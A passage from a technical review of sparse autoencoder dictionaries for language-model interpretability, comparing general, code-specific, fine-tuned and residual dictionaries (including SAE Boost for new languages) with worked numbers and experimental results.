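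Heindrich and colleagues suspect that splitting is partly responsible. Alternatively, Gemma 2 itself may represent the concept differently in each domain, since simple classifiers trained directly on its activations also transferred unevenly. Either way, a medical dictionary would not fix the split and would just lack the features for equations and celebrities.

For very narrow text, the evidence supports what Kissane's team suspected. General dictionaries can also split concepts, but none of these studies shows that narrowing the text at a fixed width reduces the splitting. Medical exam questions are far more varied than sentences about Mary and John, so how much the medical dictionaries split concepts remains unknown. Measuring this would require labelling medical concepts and counting the features that respond to each one, in general and medical dictionaries with the same L0 and at several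 widths.

Until then, it makes sense to reduce a dictionary's width when training it on a narrower range of text, as the reader who asked about refusals suggested. This would also save compute. Training could also start from an existing general dictionary, an option Kissane and colleagues left for later work.

### Code in general dictionaries

Source code is both a domain and a group of languages, so programming languages may share features too. Training on a general mixture can produce such features. In the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has about 1 million features, Templeton and colleagues found one that activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose.

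Besides spelling errors, the feature activates on division by zero, array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer and programs that exit with an error. Raising its activation on correct Python code made the model produce an error message. Lowering it strongly on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

Another feature in the same dictionary represents addition. It activates on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name if the function multiplies them. It even activates on a function that adds indirectly, by calling another function. A dictionary can evidently learn fairly abstract programming concepts without being trained only on code.

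Templeton and colleagues looked for these features to show what the dictionary could represent, so the features are little evidence of how well it covers code overall. The researchers suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error. Since a dictionary is more likely to have features for concepts that appear often in the data, one of this size should have features for errors that occur in many programming languages but miss most details of a rarely used software library.

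Researchers who study code often rely on general dictionaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Gemma Scope to look for signs that a model's code is correct. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first work to apply sparse autoencoders to bug detection also used general dictionaries. If such a study finds no feature for a bug, the model may not represent the bug, or the dictionary may have missed it.

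### Dictionaries trained on code

A few teams have trained dictionaries only on code. Tilde Research, an AI research company, released TopK dictionaries for three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in December 2024. It trained them on 1 billion tokens of Python questions and programming instructions. Training took only about nine hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, so compute is not a great obstacle to training a separate dictionary for a model of this size. The company advises against using the dictionaries for general purposes.

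*Sam Marks's Shortform* describes how Tilde Research used sparse autoencoders on a practical problem. A company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which try many unusual inputs on a program, without using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team used features to detect regular expressions and discourage the model from writing them, and compared this with using directions learned from labelled examples. The comparison tests whether features are useful, but not whether a dictionary trained on code has better features than a general one.

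The code-only suite for Qwen3.8-27B covers far more layers but was trained on much less text per layer. Koriagin and colleagues' tests on Python suggest that this amount could be enough for good reconstruction in moderately wide dictionaries, but they don't establish how stable or complete the features would be.

SAGE trains its dictionaries to find security flaws. Shan and colleagues found that in a model's deeper layers, the activations for safe and vulnerable code differed by less than 5% of the overall activation strength. An ordinary dictionary might miss such a weak signal, because representing it hardly reduces the reconstruction error.

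They therefore trained each dictionary together with a classifier, on code labelled as safe or vulnerable. The joint loss rewards features that help the classifier as well as features that reconstruct the activation. For each piece of code, the method uses only the last token's activation, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

In tests on several collections of real bugs, SAGE improved a standard measure of classification accuracy by up to 319%, and a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed models with 34 billion. SAGE also worked across 13 programming languages, though the researchers advise caution about those with little data. Because SAGE changes the training objective as well as the text, these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of text. Training a general dictionary with the same labels, or a code dictionary without them, would help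 separate the two effects.

No published study appears to have varied the share of code in a dictionary's training text while keeping everything else the same. Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, lists code among possible next steps in its summary of the medical study.

The frequency relation gives a rough prediction. Suppose a type of bug occurs once per 100,000 tokens of code and never in prose. If code makes up 5% of the mixture, a dictionary would need about 2 million live features for an even chance of learning it. It would need about 200,000 at 50% code and 100,000 with only code. Moderate upsampling may therefore provide most of the benefit for code, since going from half code to all code only halves the required number of live features and removes every other subject from the training text.

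If a dictionary learns a shared feature for a bug that occurs in many programming languages, the total share of code in its training data should matter more than the balance between Python and C. Names of library functions usually belong to one language, so their coverage would improve only with more text in that language. An experiment could test both predictions by training dictionaries of the same width on, say, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% code, with one programming language left out. It would need to measure coverage in each programming language and in English, and check whether the bug features also activate in the omitted language.

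## Fine-tuning a general dictionary on specialist text

A separate dictionary uses many of its features for things that appear in any English text, such as verbs and punctuation. Fine-tuning starts with a general dictionary that already has those features. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Jacob Drori compared fine-tuning with two alternatives, a small separate dictionary and a small residual dictionary, on the same specialist text.

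### Drori's three dictionaries

Drori studied layer 12 of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2, using collections of textbooks. Each collection covered one school or college subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, and contained 1 to 10 million tokens. The general dictionary had about 33,000 features, and the separate and residual dictionaries had about 4,000 each.

The residual dictionary takes the original activation $x$ and learns to predict the frozen general dictionary's error:

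$$e = x - \hat{x}_{\text{gen}}$$

This target leaves more features free for the subject. Suppose verbs make up 10% of the tokens in a mathematics textbook, base cases in proofs by induction make up 0.1%, and both concepts are equally strong. If neither has a feature, verbs cause 100 times as much error, so training a separate dictionary will favour verbs. But if the general dictionary already reconstructs the verb direction to within 10% of its length and has no feature for base cases, only 1% of the squared error for verbs remains, and the two concepts contribute equally to the residual dictionary's loss.

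The error can include more than missing concepts. For example, if the general dictionary makes most activations slightly too weak, the residual dictionary may use some features to correct that rather than represent mathematical concepts.

### Reconstruction and new features

Drori first measured how much of the damage from the general dictionary's reconstruction each method repaired. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the model's normal loss on the textbooks, $L_{\text{gen}}$ its loss with the general reconstruction spliced in, and $L$ its loss with the new reconstruction. The share of the loss recovered is

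$$R = \frac{L_{\text{gen}} - L}{L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if the normal loss is 2.0, the general dictionary raises it to 2.4 and the new one brings it down to 2.1, the new dictionary has recovered 75%. (The formula Drori printed gives the share that remains, which is 25% here.)

The fine-tuned and separate dictionaries recovered slightly more than the residual one at the same L0. For the residual dictionary, L0 also includes the active features of the general dictionary. A separate dictionary with 4,000 features did about as well as a fine-tuned one with eight times as many. A single school subject may need relatively few features for good reconstruction.

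The ranking changed when Drori measured how often each feature activated on OpenWebText, the general web corpus. Features in the residual dictionary typically activated much less often than those in the other two, as one would expect of specialist concepts. The fine-tuned dictionary's frequencies were almost identical to the general dictionary's.

He then measured the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned feature and its closest match in the general dictionary, separately for decoder and encoder directions. Fine-tuning had changed the decoder only slightly and the encoder, which determines when features activate, even less. The features therefore still activated most strongly on the same passages. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading those passages, so they would interpret the fine-tuned features the same way as the old ones.

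For this reason, Drori left the fine-tuned dictionary out of the human ratings. He and a colleague, Wilson Wu, drew 100 random features from each of two dictionaries for college mathematics, the separate one and the residual one. They described what each feature responds to and scored it from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it), without knowing which dictionary it came from. The residual features scored higher on average, and a second test with biology textbooks gave similar results.

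During the ratings, they also marked 22 of the 200 residual features and 7 of the 200 separate ones as especially good. One of the residual features responded to base cases in proofs by induction, and another to natural selection changing the frequency of genes. A difference this large is unlikely to come from the random choice of features alone, but Drori says the marking was mostly for fun and reflected personal taste.

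Drori also cautions that he tested one model and only a few datasets. The amount of text is another limitation. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on repeated text, a dictionary of about 16,000 features reached an explained variance of 0.580 when it trained repeatedly on 1 million distinct tokens, compared with 0.639 on 128 million distinct tokens. A dictionary with 4,000 features should need less text, but the smallest textbook collections may still have been too small for stable features.

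### How reconstruction can improve without new concepts

Fine-tuning can make a dictionary fit new text better by slightly adjusting its existing features. Suppose a feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the best direction for the same concept in physics textbooks. Even with the ideal activation strength, the feature misses $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, of the squared length of the concept's vector. Rotating the decoder direction by about 18 degrees removes this error. If the encoder stays the same, the feature still activates on the same tokens.

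Fine-tuning can also change the dictionary's constant vector. If activations on physics text are all shifted by about the same amount from those on web text, adding that shift to the constant vector improves their reconstruction without changing any features.

Training also favours such adjustments. In a ReLU dictionary, an inactive feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. When a token contains a concept that has no feature, training mainly adjusts the features already active on that token. Dead features could come to represent the new concepts, but usually only if the loss includes an extra term for them, like the one Gao and colleagues used.

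In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) fine-tuned dictionaries on only 15 to 25 million tokens, using a training loss that also penalised changes in the language model's predictions. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in the language model's loss that the dictionaries' reconstructions had caused.

A much more limited correction achieved over half of this gain. It could move many features, but only along two directions in each set of weights. Two directions are far too few to add thousands of new concepts. Other corrections, such as adjusting the language model instead of the dictionary, produced similar gains, and combining them with fine-tuning added little. Karvonen concludes that all these methods fix the same simple error.

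In three of the four dictionaries Karvonen examined, the decoder changed more than the encoder, as in Drori's experiment. The exception was a ReLU dictionary with about 16,000 features. However, Karvonen fine-tuned the dictionaries on the same kind of text they were first trained on, so his results show how reconstruction can improve without new concepts, but not how a dictionary adapts to a new subject.

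Better reconstruction did not consistently make the features more useful in his tests. In ReLU dictionaries, single features became better at detecting known concepts, but removing features became less effective at stopping a classifier from relying on irrelevant information.

### The cost of running the language model

Fine-tuning a wide dictionary takes more compute than training a small one, but Drori notes that the difference is minor because most of the compute goes into running the language model to get the activations. A rough calculation supports this. Running Gemma 2B takes about 4 billion arithmetic operations per token. Training adds about 0.8 billion for a wide dictionary with 33,000 features and 0.1 billion for a small one with 4,000. Fine-tuning the wide dictionary would therefore take about 17% more compute in total than training the small separate one. Training the residual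 dictionary takes an amount in between, because each activation also has to go through the general dictionary.

The balance changes if researchers store and reuse the activations. Koriagin and colleagues point out that one run of the model can then supply activations for dictionaries of different widths and types. Storing Gemma 2B activations for 10 million tokens takes about 41 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With ten passes over the stored activations, fine-tuning takes about 12 billion operations per distinct token in total, and the small separate dictionary takes about 5 billion. Storage reduces the computation per pass for every method but makes the dictionary's width matter more.

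### Retrieving specialist text from a small sample

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, found more benefits from fine-tuning. Their "specialized sparse autoencoders" are fine-tuned general dictionaries, although Drori uses the same name for his residual dictionaries. Their main experiments used the same layer of Gemma 2B as Drori's and started from a general dictionary of about 16,000 features trained on OpenWebText.

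They assumed that a researcher has only a small sample of the relevant text. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and searched OpenWebText for similar passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They tried several ways of searching:

- **Word matching** ranks passages by the words they share with the sample, giving more weight to rare words.
- **Dense retrieval** uses a neural network to turn the sample and each passage into vectors, then selects the passages whose vectors are closest to the sample's. It can find a passage about the same subject even if the wording is different.
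- **Gradient matching** checks whether a training step on a passage would also reduce the dictionary's loss on the sample. This takes more compute, so the researchers first used one of the other methods to narrow the corpus to 1%.

They fine-tuned the general dictionary on the retrieved text for 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each. That is about 4.1 million tokens, so training probably used less than a third of the text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the general dictionary on ordinary OpenWebText.

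At the same L0, dictionaries trained on text from any of the retrieval methods preserved Gemma's predictions on physics papers better than one trained on ordinary web text. Dense retrieval beat word matching, and adding gradient matching improved the results slightly further. On physics questions and answers, which have a different format from the papers, word matching did much worse. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens also improved the results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers, probably because the dictionary had adapted to the format of the papers.

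The researchers retrieved the physics passages from the same corpus used to train the general dictionary, so fine-tuning may not have added any new text. It mainly made physics text far more frequent, so the method resembles extreme upsampling at the end of training.

### Giving more weight to the worst reconstructions

Even within physics text, common concepts dominate the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \ldots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

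$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

The tilt $t$ controls how strongly training focuses on the examples with the highest loss. The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. Each training step weights example $i$ in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$, where $L_i$ is the example's loss.

Suppose a batch contains two examples, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3.

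| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of the better reconstruction | Weight of the worse reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 below the highest loss gets less than 1% of the weight given to the highest-loss example, so a few examples can determine almost the whole training step.

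In a small test on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the largest errors and made reconstruction of rare tokens better and more consistent, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, the tilted dictionaries preserved Gemma's predictions about as well as the ordinary fine-tuned ones when L0 was between 85 and 100, but did worse outside this range.

The tilt also made features easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of features, and those for the tilted dictionaries more accurately predicted which new passages would activate a feature than those for the dictionary fine-tuned on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning on physics text without the tilt improved reconstruction but not these predictions.

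Damaged text, leftover page code or an unusually strong activation can cause a large reconstruction error even when no rare concept is present, and the tilt would then direct training towards these cases. The researchers warn that high tilts can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

### Rare tokens and worst-group accuracy

To test coverage of rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's predictions. They counted a token as covered if it appeared on at least one feature's list, then grouped the tokens by frequency in physics papers. At an L0 of about 100, the dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved physics text covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on ordinary web text. Many of the additional tokens were physics terms. Adding the tilt shifted coverage further towards rare tokens.

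However, this test uses only the decoder. Slightly rotating a feature's direction can bring a physics term into its top ten without changing when the feature activates. So coverage can improve even if, as Drori found, fine-tuning mostly adjusts old features.

The published descriptions suggest that some features changed more than this. Of the first ten features, six were active on physics papers both before and after fine-tuning. Four of these kept much the same description, such as mathematical notation or abbreviations in citations. Of the other two, one had responded to commas and quotation marks and now responded to the word "by" before a variable, and one had responded to noun phrases and now responded to digits. A language model wrote these descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the labelling.

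Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning the dictionary helps remove a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier predicts from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. It had learned to rely on gender because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers removed the features that contributed most to this reliance, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

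For this test, they used Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features. They fine-tuned the dictionaries on 8 million tokens retrieved from the Pile using just five biographies as examples. They repeated the test after cutting the general dictionaries to 4,096 features, to imitate dictionaries that lack many relevant concepts.

| Dictionaries | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after retraining the classifier |
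|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut, then fine-tuned | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning the full dictionaries raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but only by 0.5 points when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features. Fine-tuning is therefore most useful when the classifier can't be retrained. The method used labelled biographies from the balanced groups to decide which features to remove, and researchers often lack such labels.

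The results for the cut dictionaries suggest that fine-tuning can restore missing concepts as well as adjust existing features. But removing seven-eighths of a dictionary's features badly damages it, and further training on almost any text would probably repair some of that. Unlike the physics experiment, this one did not compare the results with dictionaries fine-tuned on ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the retrieved biographies.

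### From a subject to a language

Finding text in a particular language is usually easier than finding text about physics, because an automatic classifier can identify the language without any sample passages. Retrieval could still help within a language, for example to find Swahili legal text, if the search method works well in Swahili. If most of the available text in a language is religious translations and short encyclopaedia articles, a fine-tuned dictionary may adapt to those formats and reconstruct conversations poorly.

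The tilted loss could help with a mixture of languages, since the worst reconstructions would often come from languages that the dictionary covers poorly. Training would then give these languages more weight without anyone setting their shares. But it would also give more weight to noisy text, as upsampling does.

A new language is a larger change than a new subject. An English physics textbook still has English grammar and mostly familiar words, whereas a Russian text has different vocabulary, grammar and script and can be about anything. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested a general Qwen2.5 7B dictionary trained on English educational web pages. Its explained variance was 0.72 on similar pages, 0.70 on United Nations debates, 0.57 on chemistry and 0.46 on Russian.

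They then fine-tuned the whole dictionary on 1 billion tokens of Russian, at least 100 times as much text as any of Drori's textbook collections. On Russian, explained variance rose from 0.455 to 0.829 and L0 fell from 57 to 50. On general text, explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.517 and L0 rose from 50 to 66, so the features probably no longer activated in the same way as before. Drori's finding that the encoder barely changes may therefore apply only to short training runs.

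With the same text and settings, fine-tuning minimises the same loss as training a separate dictionary and differs only in where training starts. A short run will keep the dictionary close to the general one, while a long run on Russian may turn it into something much like a separate Russian dictionary. A higher learning rate also moves the features further in the same number of tokens.

The researchers also tried keeping the general dictionary and adding only the 1,024 features whose directions had changed most in fine-tuning. This raised explained variance on Russian to only 0.505, an increase about 13% as large as the one from full fine-tuning. Most of the improvement from full fine-tuning may have come from modest changes to many features, or from features that work well only together. It evidently did not come from a small group of new features that would work on their own. The comparison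 doesn't include descriptions of the fine-tuned features, so we don't know how many came to represent Russian words or grammar.

Experiments with images also suggest that larger changes in the data move features further. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Llama Scope dictionaries on activations from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that can process images. They used 50,000 pairs of images and questions. When they trained only on the question text, features in every layer stayed close to their original directions. When they included the images, many features in the early layers rotated strongly, but those in later layers rotated less.

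Starting from the existing dictionaries still helped. With images and text together, the fine-tuned dictionaries left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 5.0% for dictionaries trained from random weights on the same 31.6 million tokens. A new language probably differs from the original training data more than English questions do, but less than images do. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the training text needed even if many features change meaning, but researchers would have to check the old interpretations before relying on them.

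Fine-tuning also keeps each feature at the same index in the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to track how individual features change when the language model itself is fine-tuned. The same approach could show which features in an English dictionary change when the dictionary is fine-tuned on Russian.

There is little other evidence on new languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* trained its English-only and 21-language dictionaries separately, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning the English ones would have given similar results with less training. Fine-tuning also has a practical drawback for researchers who study many languages. Fine-tuning a copy for each of ten languages would produce ten full-width dictionaries, and the same feature number could come to represent something different in each.

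## Adding a small dictionary for each language

Residual dictionaries avoid both problems because they leave the general dictionary unchanged and add only a few features for each language. Drori had tried the idea on English textbooks. In July 2025, Koriagin and colleagues at the Russian technology company T-Tech tested it on whole languages and called the method SAE Boost.

### How SAE Boost works

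The researchers froze their general Qwen2.5 7B dictionary, which they had trained for layer 24 on FineWeb-Edu, and trained a residual dictionary for each language or subject on 1 billion tokens. Each residual dictionary has 1,024 features, with about 5 active per token, compared with about 50 in the general dictionary. The combined reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs:

$$x \approx \hat{x}_{\text{gen}} + \sum_i \hat{e}^{(i)}$$

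Here $\hat{e}^{(i)}$ is the error that residual dictionary $i$ predicts.

The researchers left the decoder's constant vector out of the residual dictionaries, so each one outputs exactly zero when none of its features are active. With the vector, a Russian residual dictionary would shift the reconstruction of every English sentence, even if none of its features were active.

The features also have to stay inactive on English. A dictionary that always kept its five strongest activations would add something to every English token, so the researchers trained with BatchTopK and then gave the features fixed activation thresholds, as the Tiny Aya team did. With thresholds, adding the Russian dictionary left explained variance on general English text unchanged at 0.719 and L0 at 50.

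### Results for seven languages

The last column of the table shows how much of the variance that the general dictionary missed was recovered by the residual one.

| Language | Explained variance, general dictionary | With residual dictionary | L0 before and after | Missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | 58, 63 | 53% |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57, 62 | 50% |
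| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 | 52, 57 | 49% |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 | 54, 59 | 43% |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 | 53, 58 | 44% |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 | 52, 57 | 39% |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 | 48, 53 | 41% |

The general dictionary did worst on Japanese, and the researchers attribute the large gain from adding a residual dictionary for Japanese to its writing system and its distance from English. With residual dictionaries, the seven languages have similar scores, and all except Japanese score above the 0.719 for general English text. They need slightly more active features than English to reach these scores.

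The residual dictionary also greatly improved Qwen's predictions. When the general dictionary's reconstruction replaced Qwen's activations, the loss on Russian was 4.716, and adding the residual dictionary reduced it to 2.060. The typical probability that Qwen gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 0.9% to 13%. The paper describes the loss figures as changes in loss, but they are almost certainly the loss itself, since the general dictionary scores 2.385 even on English. Without Qwen's normal loss on Russian for comparison, it is unclear how much damage remains.

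Five active features can add a surprising amount, given that more than 50 general ones explain less than half of the variance in Russian. The first few also produced most of the gain on United Nations debates, where the researchers varied the number of active features. Five raised explained variance from 0.693 to 0.774, and 50 raised it only to 0.798.

One possible reason is that activations on Russian text differ from those on English text by a roughly constant shift. A single feature that is active on almost every Russian token could correct this shift, but a researcher could learn from it only that the text is Russian. As a control, one could add the general dictionary's average error on Russian to its reconstructions as a constant vector, with no new features, and measure how much of the gain remains.

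The small width also limits how many Russian concepts the dictionary can represent. If the frequency relation from Claude 3 Sonnet holds here, a concept would have to occur about once per 1,000 tokens of Russian to have an even chance of getting one of 1,024 features. Common words and grammatical endings would occur that often, but few institutions or places would. A general dictionary with about 33,000 live features would represent equally rare Russian concepts if Russian made up 3% of its training text. The estimate is rough, partly because the residual dictionary doesn't need features for concepts that the general one already reconstructs well.

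The direct evidence that the new features are meaningful comes from chemistry. A language model described each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description identified passages that activate it. The average score was 0.75 for the chemistry features and 0.67 for a sample of general ones, but the difference may partly reflect the text, because they tested the chemistry features on chemistry text and the general features on web pages. One new feature responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar general features respond to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. A similar test on Russian would show whether the new features represent words and grammar or mostly the fact that the text is in Russian.

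### The smaller gain on Llama 3.1

Koriagin and colleagues also trained residual dictionaries for a public Llama Scope dictionary at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The results were close to those for Qwen2.5 on chemistry and United Nations debates, but very different on Russian.

| Text | Model | General dictionary | With residual dictionary | Missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen2.5 | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
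| | Llama 3.1 | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| United Nations debates | Qwen2.5 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |
| Russian | Qwen2.5 | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |

The Llama Scope dictionary already reconstructed Russian almost as well as general English text, on which it scored 0.672. This left less error for a small dictionary to correct, and the remaining error was apparently harder to capture with a few features. The paper does not explain the difference, but it is probably due to the text on which the two general dictionaries were trained.

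The Qwen dictionary was trained on almost no Russian. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, which keeps only pages that an automatic classifier identifies as English with a score of at least 0.65 (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

Llama Scope's training text, SlimPajama, probably contains a little Russian. It is a cleaned version of RedPajama-V1, which *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that this data included Wikipedia in 20 languages, among them Russian and three others that use Cyrillic script. The dataset card for Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B* says the text is mostly English, with some other languages in the Wikipedia part, which is 3.8% of the total. If the 20 languages had equal shares of that part, Russian would make up about 0.2% of SlimPajama.

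If such a small share explains the difference, a general dictionary may need only a little text in a language to learn its strongest features. This would favour mild upsampling over a separate dictionary for each language. But Llama Scope does not mention Wikipedia among its examples of SlimPajama training subsets, so its dictionaries may have been trained on less Russian than this estimate suggests.

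The models could also be responsible. Llama 3.1 may represent Russian and English more similarly than Qwen2.5 does. Layer 24 is also closer to the end in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, than in Llama 3.1, which has 32, and languages may share fewer features near the end of a model. Training several dictionaries on the same Qwen layer with 0%, 0.2%, 1% and 5% Russian would separate the effect of the training text from that of the model.

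The good Russian score also makes it less likely that Llama Scope failed at steering because it was trained on too little text in other languages, but the steering tests used different layers.

### Extension, stitching and fine-tuning

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three other ways of adapting the Qwen dictionary. Each method used 1 billion tokens of Russian, and all except full fine-tuning added 1,024 features.

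| Method | Explained variance on Russian | L0 on Russian | Explained variance on general text | L0 on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary only | 0.455 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Extension | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 | 66 |

**Extension** adds new features directly to the general dictionary and trains only those. It is more similar to SAE Boost than the different names suggest. If the old features behave as before and the new ones contribute $\hat{e}$, the reconstruction errors are identical:

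$$\|x - (\hat{x}_{\text{gen}} + \hat{e})\|^2 = \|(x - \hat{x}_{\text{gen}}) - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The different results must therefore come from other parts of the training, such as the initial weights or how each method limits the number of active features (L0). A residual dictionary has its own limit of about five active features. Extension raised L0 on Russian by 14, which explains at least part of its higher score. On United Nations debates, raising the residual dictionary's limit from 5 to 20 added 0.014 to explained variance. A similar gain on Russian would close most of the gap between the two methods.

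SAE Boost has a clearer advantage on general text, where extension lost 0.011. The researchers suspect the new features compete with the old ones. They also found that, on United Nations debates, extension produced features more similar to existing ones than SAE Boost did.

**Stitching** moves features from one trained dictionary into another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to compare dictionaries of different widths. They divide the larger dictionary's features into novel features, which add information the smaller dictionary lacks, and reconstruction features, which overlap with features it already has. For dictionaries trained on GPT-2, they counted a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

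Adding an overlapping feature can make the reconstruction worse by adding the same concept twice. If the old dictionary reconstructs a concept perfectly and the new feature adds the same vector again, the result is twice as long as it should be, and the error is as large as if the dictionary had no feature for the concept. Leask and colleagues avoid this by removing the old features when they insert overlapping ones.

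Koriagin and colleagues used a simpler version, adding the 1,024 features that fine-tuning had changed most. They think these features were poor at capturing new concepts because training had started from features for general text. Double counting is another possible reason, since a feature can change a lot in fine-tuning and still overlap with other features in the original dictionary.

Full fine-tuning did best on Russian, leaving 17.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.5% for SAE Boost. Full fine-tuning can adjust every feature, and all of the roughly 50 active ones can serve the new language. SAE Boost has to keep the general dictionary's poor reconstruction of Russian and correct it with five features.

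### Catastrophic forgetting

The fine-tuned dictionary became much worse on English, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *SAE-FD* (2026), which studies this problem in language models, attributes it to interference between what a model learns for different tasks. Here, the training loss was computed only on Russian text, so it didn't penalize changes that harmed English.

Features that are never active on Russian should change little, so the damage probably comes mostly from features active in both languages and from the constant vector. If the constant vector moves towards the average Russian activation, every English reconstruction shifts with it. Restoring the old constant vector and retesting the dictionary on English would show how much this shift contributes to the damage.

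Fine-tuning on Russian caused no more forgetting than fine-tuning on a new subject in English. On general text, explained variance fell to 0.517 after fine-tuning on Russian, 0.515 after United Nations debates and 0.448 after chemistry, while L0 rose to 66, 81 and 95 respectively. The Russian web pages cover many subjects, so fine-tuning on them may have preserved features that neither the debates nor the chemistry text used.

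The usual remedy is to mix some of the old text into the new. Koriagin and colleagues tried fine-tuning on several mixtures of general text and United Nations debates, for different numbers of training steps. They plotted explained variance on one kind of text against the other, and SAE Boost came closer than any fine-tuned dictionary to the corner where both are high. The paper gives these results only as a plot, without listing the scores or the mixtures. It has no similar comparison for Russian, where full fine-tuning improved on the general dictionary much more than it did on the debates. Russian would be a harder test for SAE Boost, because fine-tuning on a mixture with a little English might keep most of that gain.

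Forgetting matters less if researchers can choose a dictionary for each text. They could use the general dictionary for English and the fine-tuned one for Russian, and get the best score in the table for both languages. However, neither dictionary is suitable for text that switches between languages. SAE Boost keeps the general features' encoder and decoder weights the same in every language, so researchers don't have to interpret those features again.

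### Using several residual dictionaries together

The researchers also combined the residual dictionaries for Russian, chemistry and United Nations debates.

| Text | Explained variance with one residual dictionary | With all three | L0 with one | L0 with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.725 | 0.714 | 62 | 66 |
| Chemistry | 0.716 | 0.711 | 52 | 54 |
| United Nations debates | 0.774 | 0.770 | 61 | 62 |

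The losses are small, though largest on Russian. The other two dictionaries together added about four active features per Russian token, although neither was trained on Russian. Each dictionary had learned separately to correct the general dictionary's error, so when two respond to the same part of the error, their combined correction can be too large.

With all three small dictionaries added, explained variance on general text was between 0.712 and 0.715, compared with about 0.719 for the general dictionary alone. The paper gives three slightly different values for the same combination, so differences of about 0.003 between methods probably mean little. Extension did worse when it included features for all three kinds of text, with explained variance of 0.701 to 0.708 on general text and 81 active features per token on Russian.

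Training the dictionaries in sequence could reduce the overlap. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a form of boosting in which each new dictionary learns the error left by all the earlier ones. A Polish dictionary trained after a Russian one would not have to relearn what the Russian one already corrects. But removing or replacing the Russian dictionary would leave the Polish one correcting the wrong error. SAE Boost's dictionaries are independent, so researchers can add or remove any of them.

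The test included only one language other than English. Interference could be stronger between similar languages such as Portuguese and Italian, because many features for one may also respond to the other. A classifier could identify the language and activate only the matching dictionary, but this would work less well for sentences that mix languages.

### The danger of too little training

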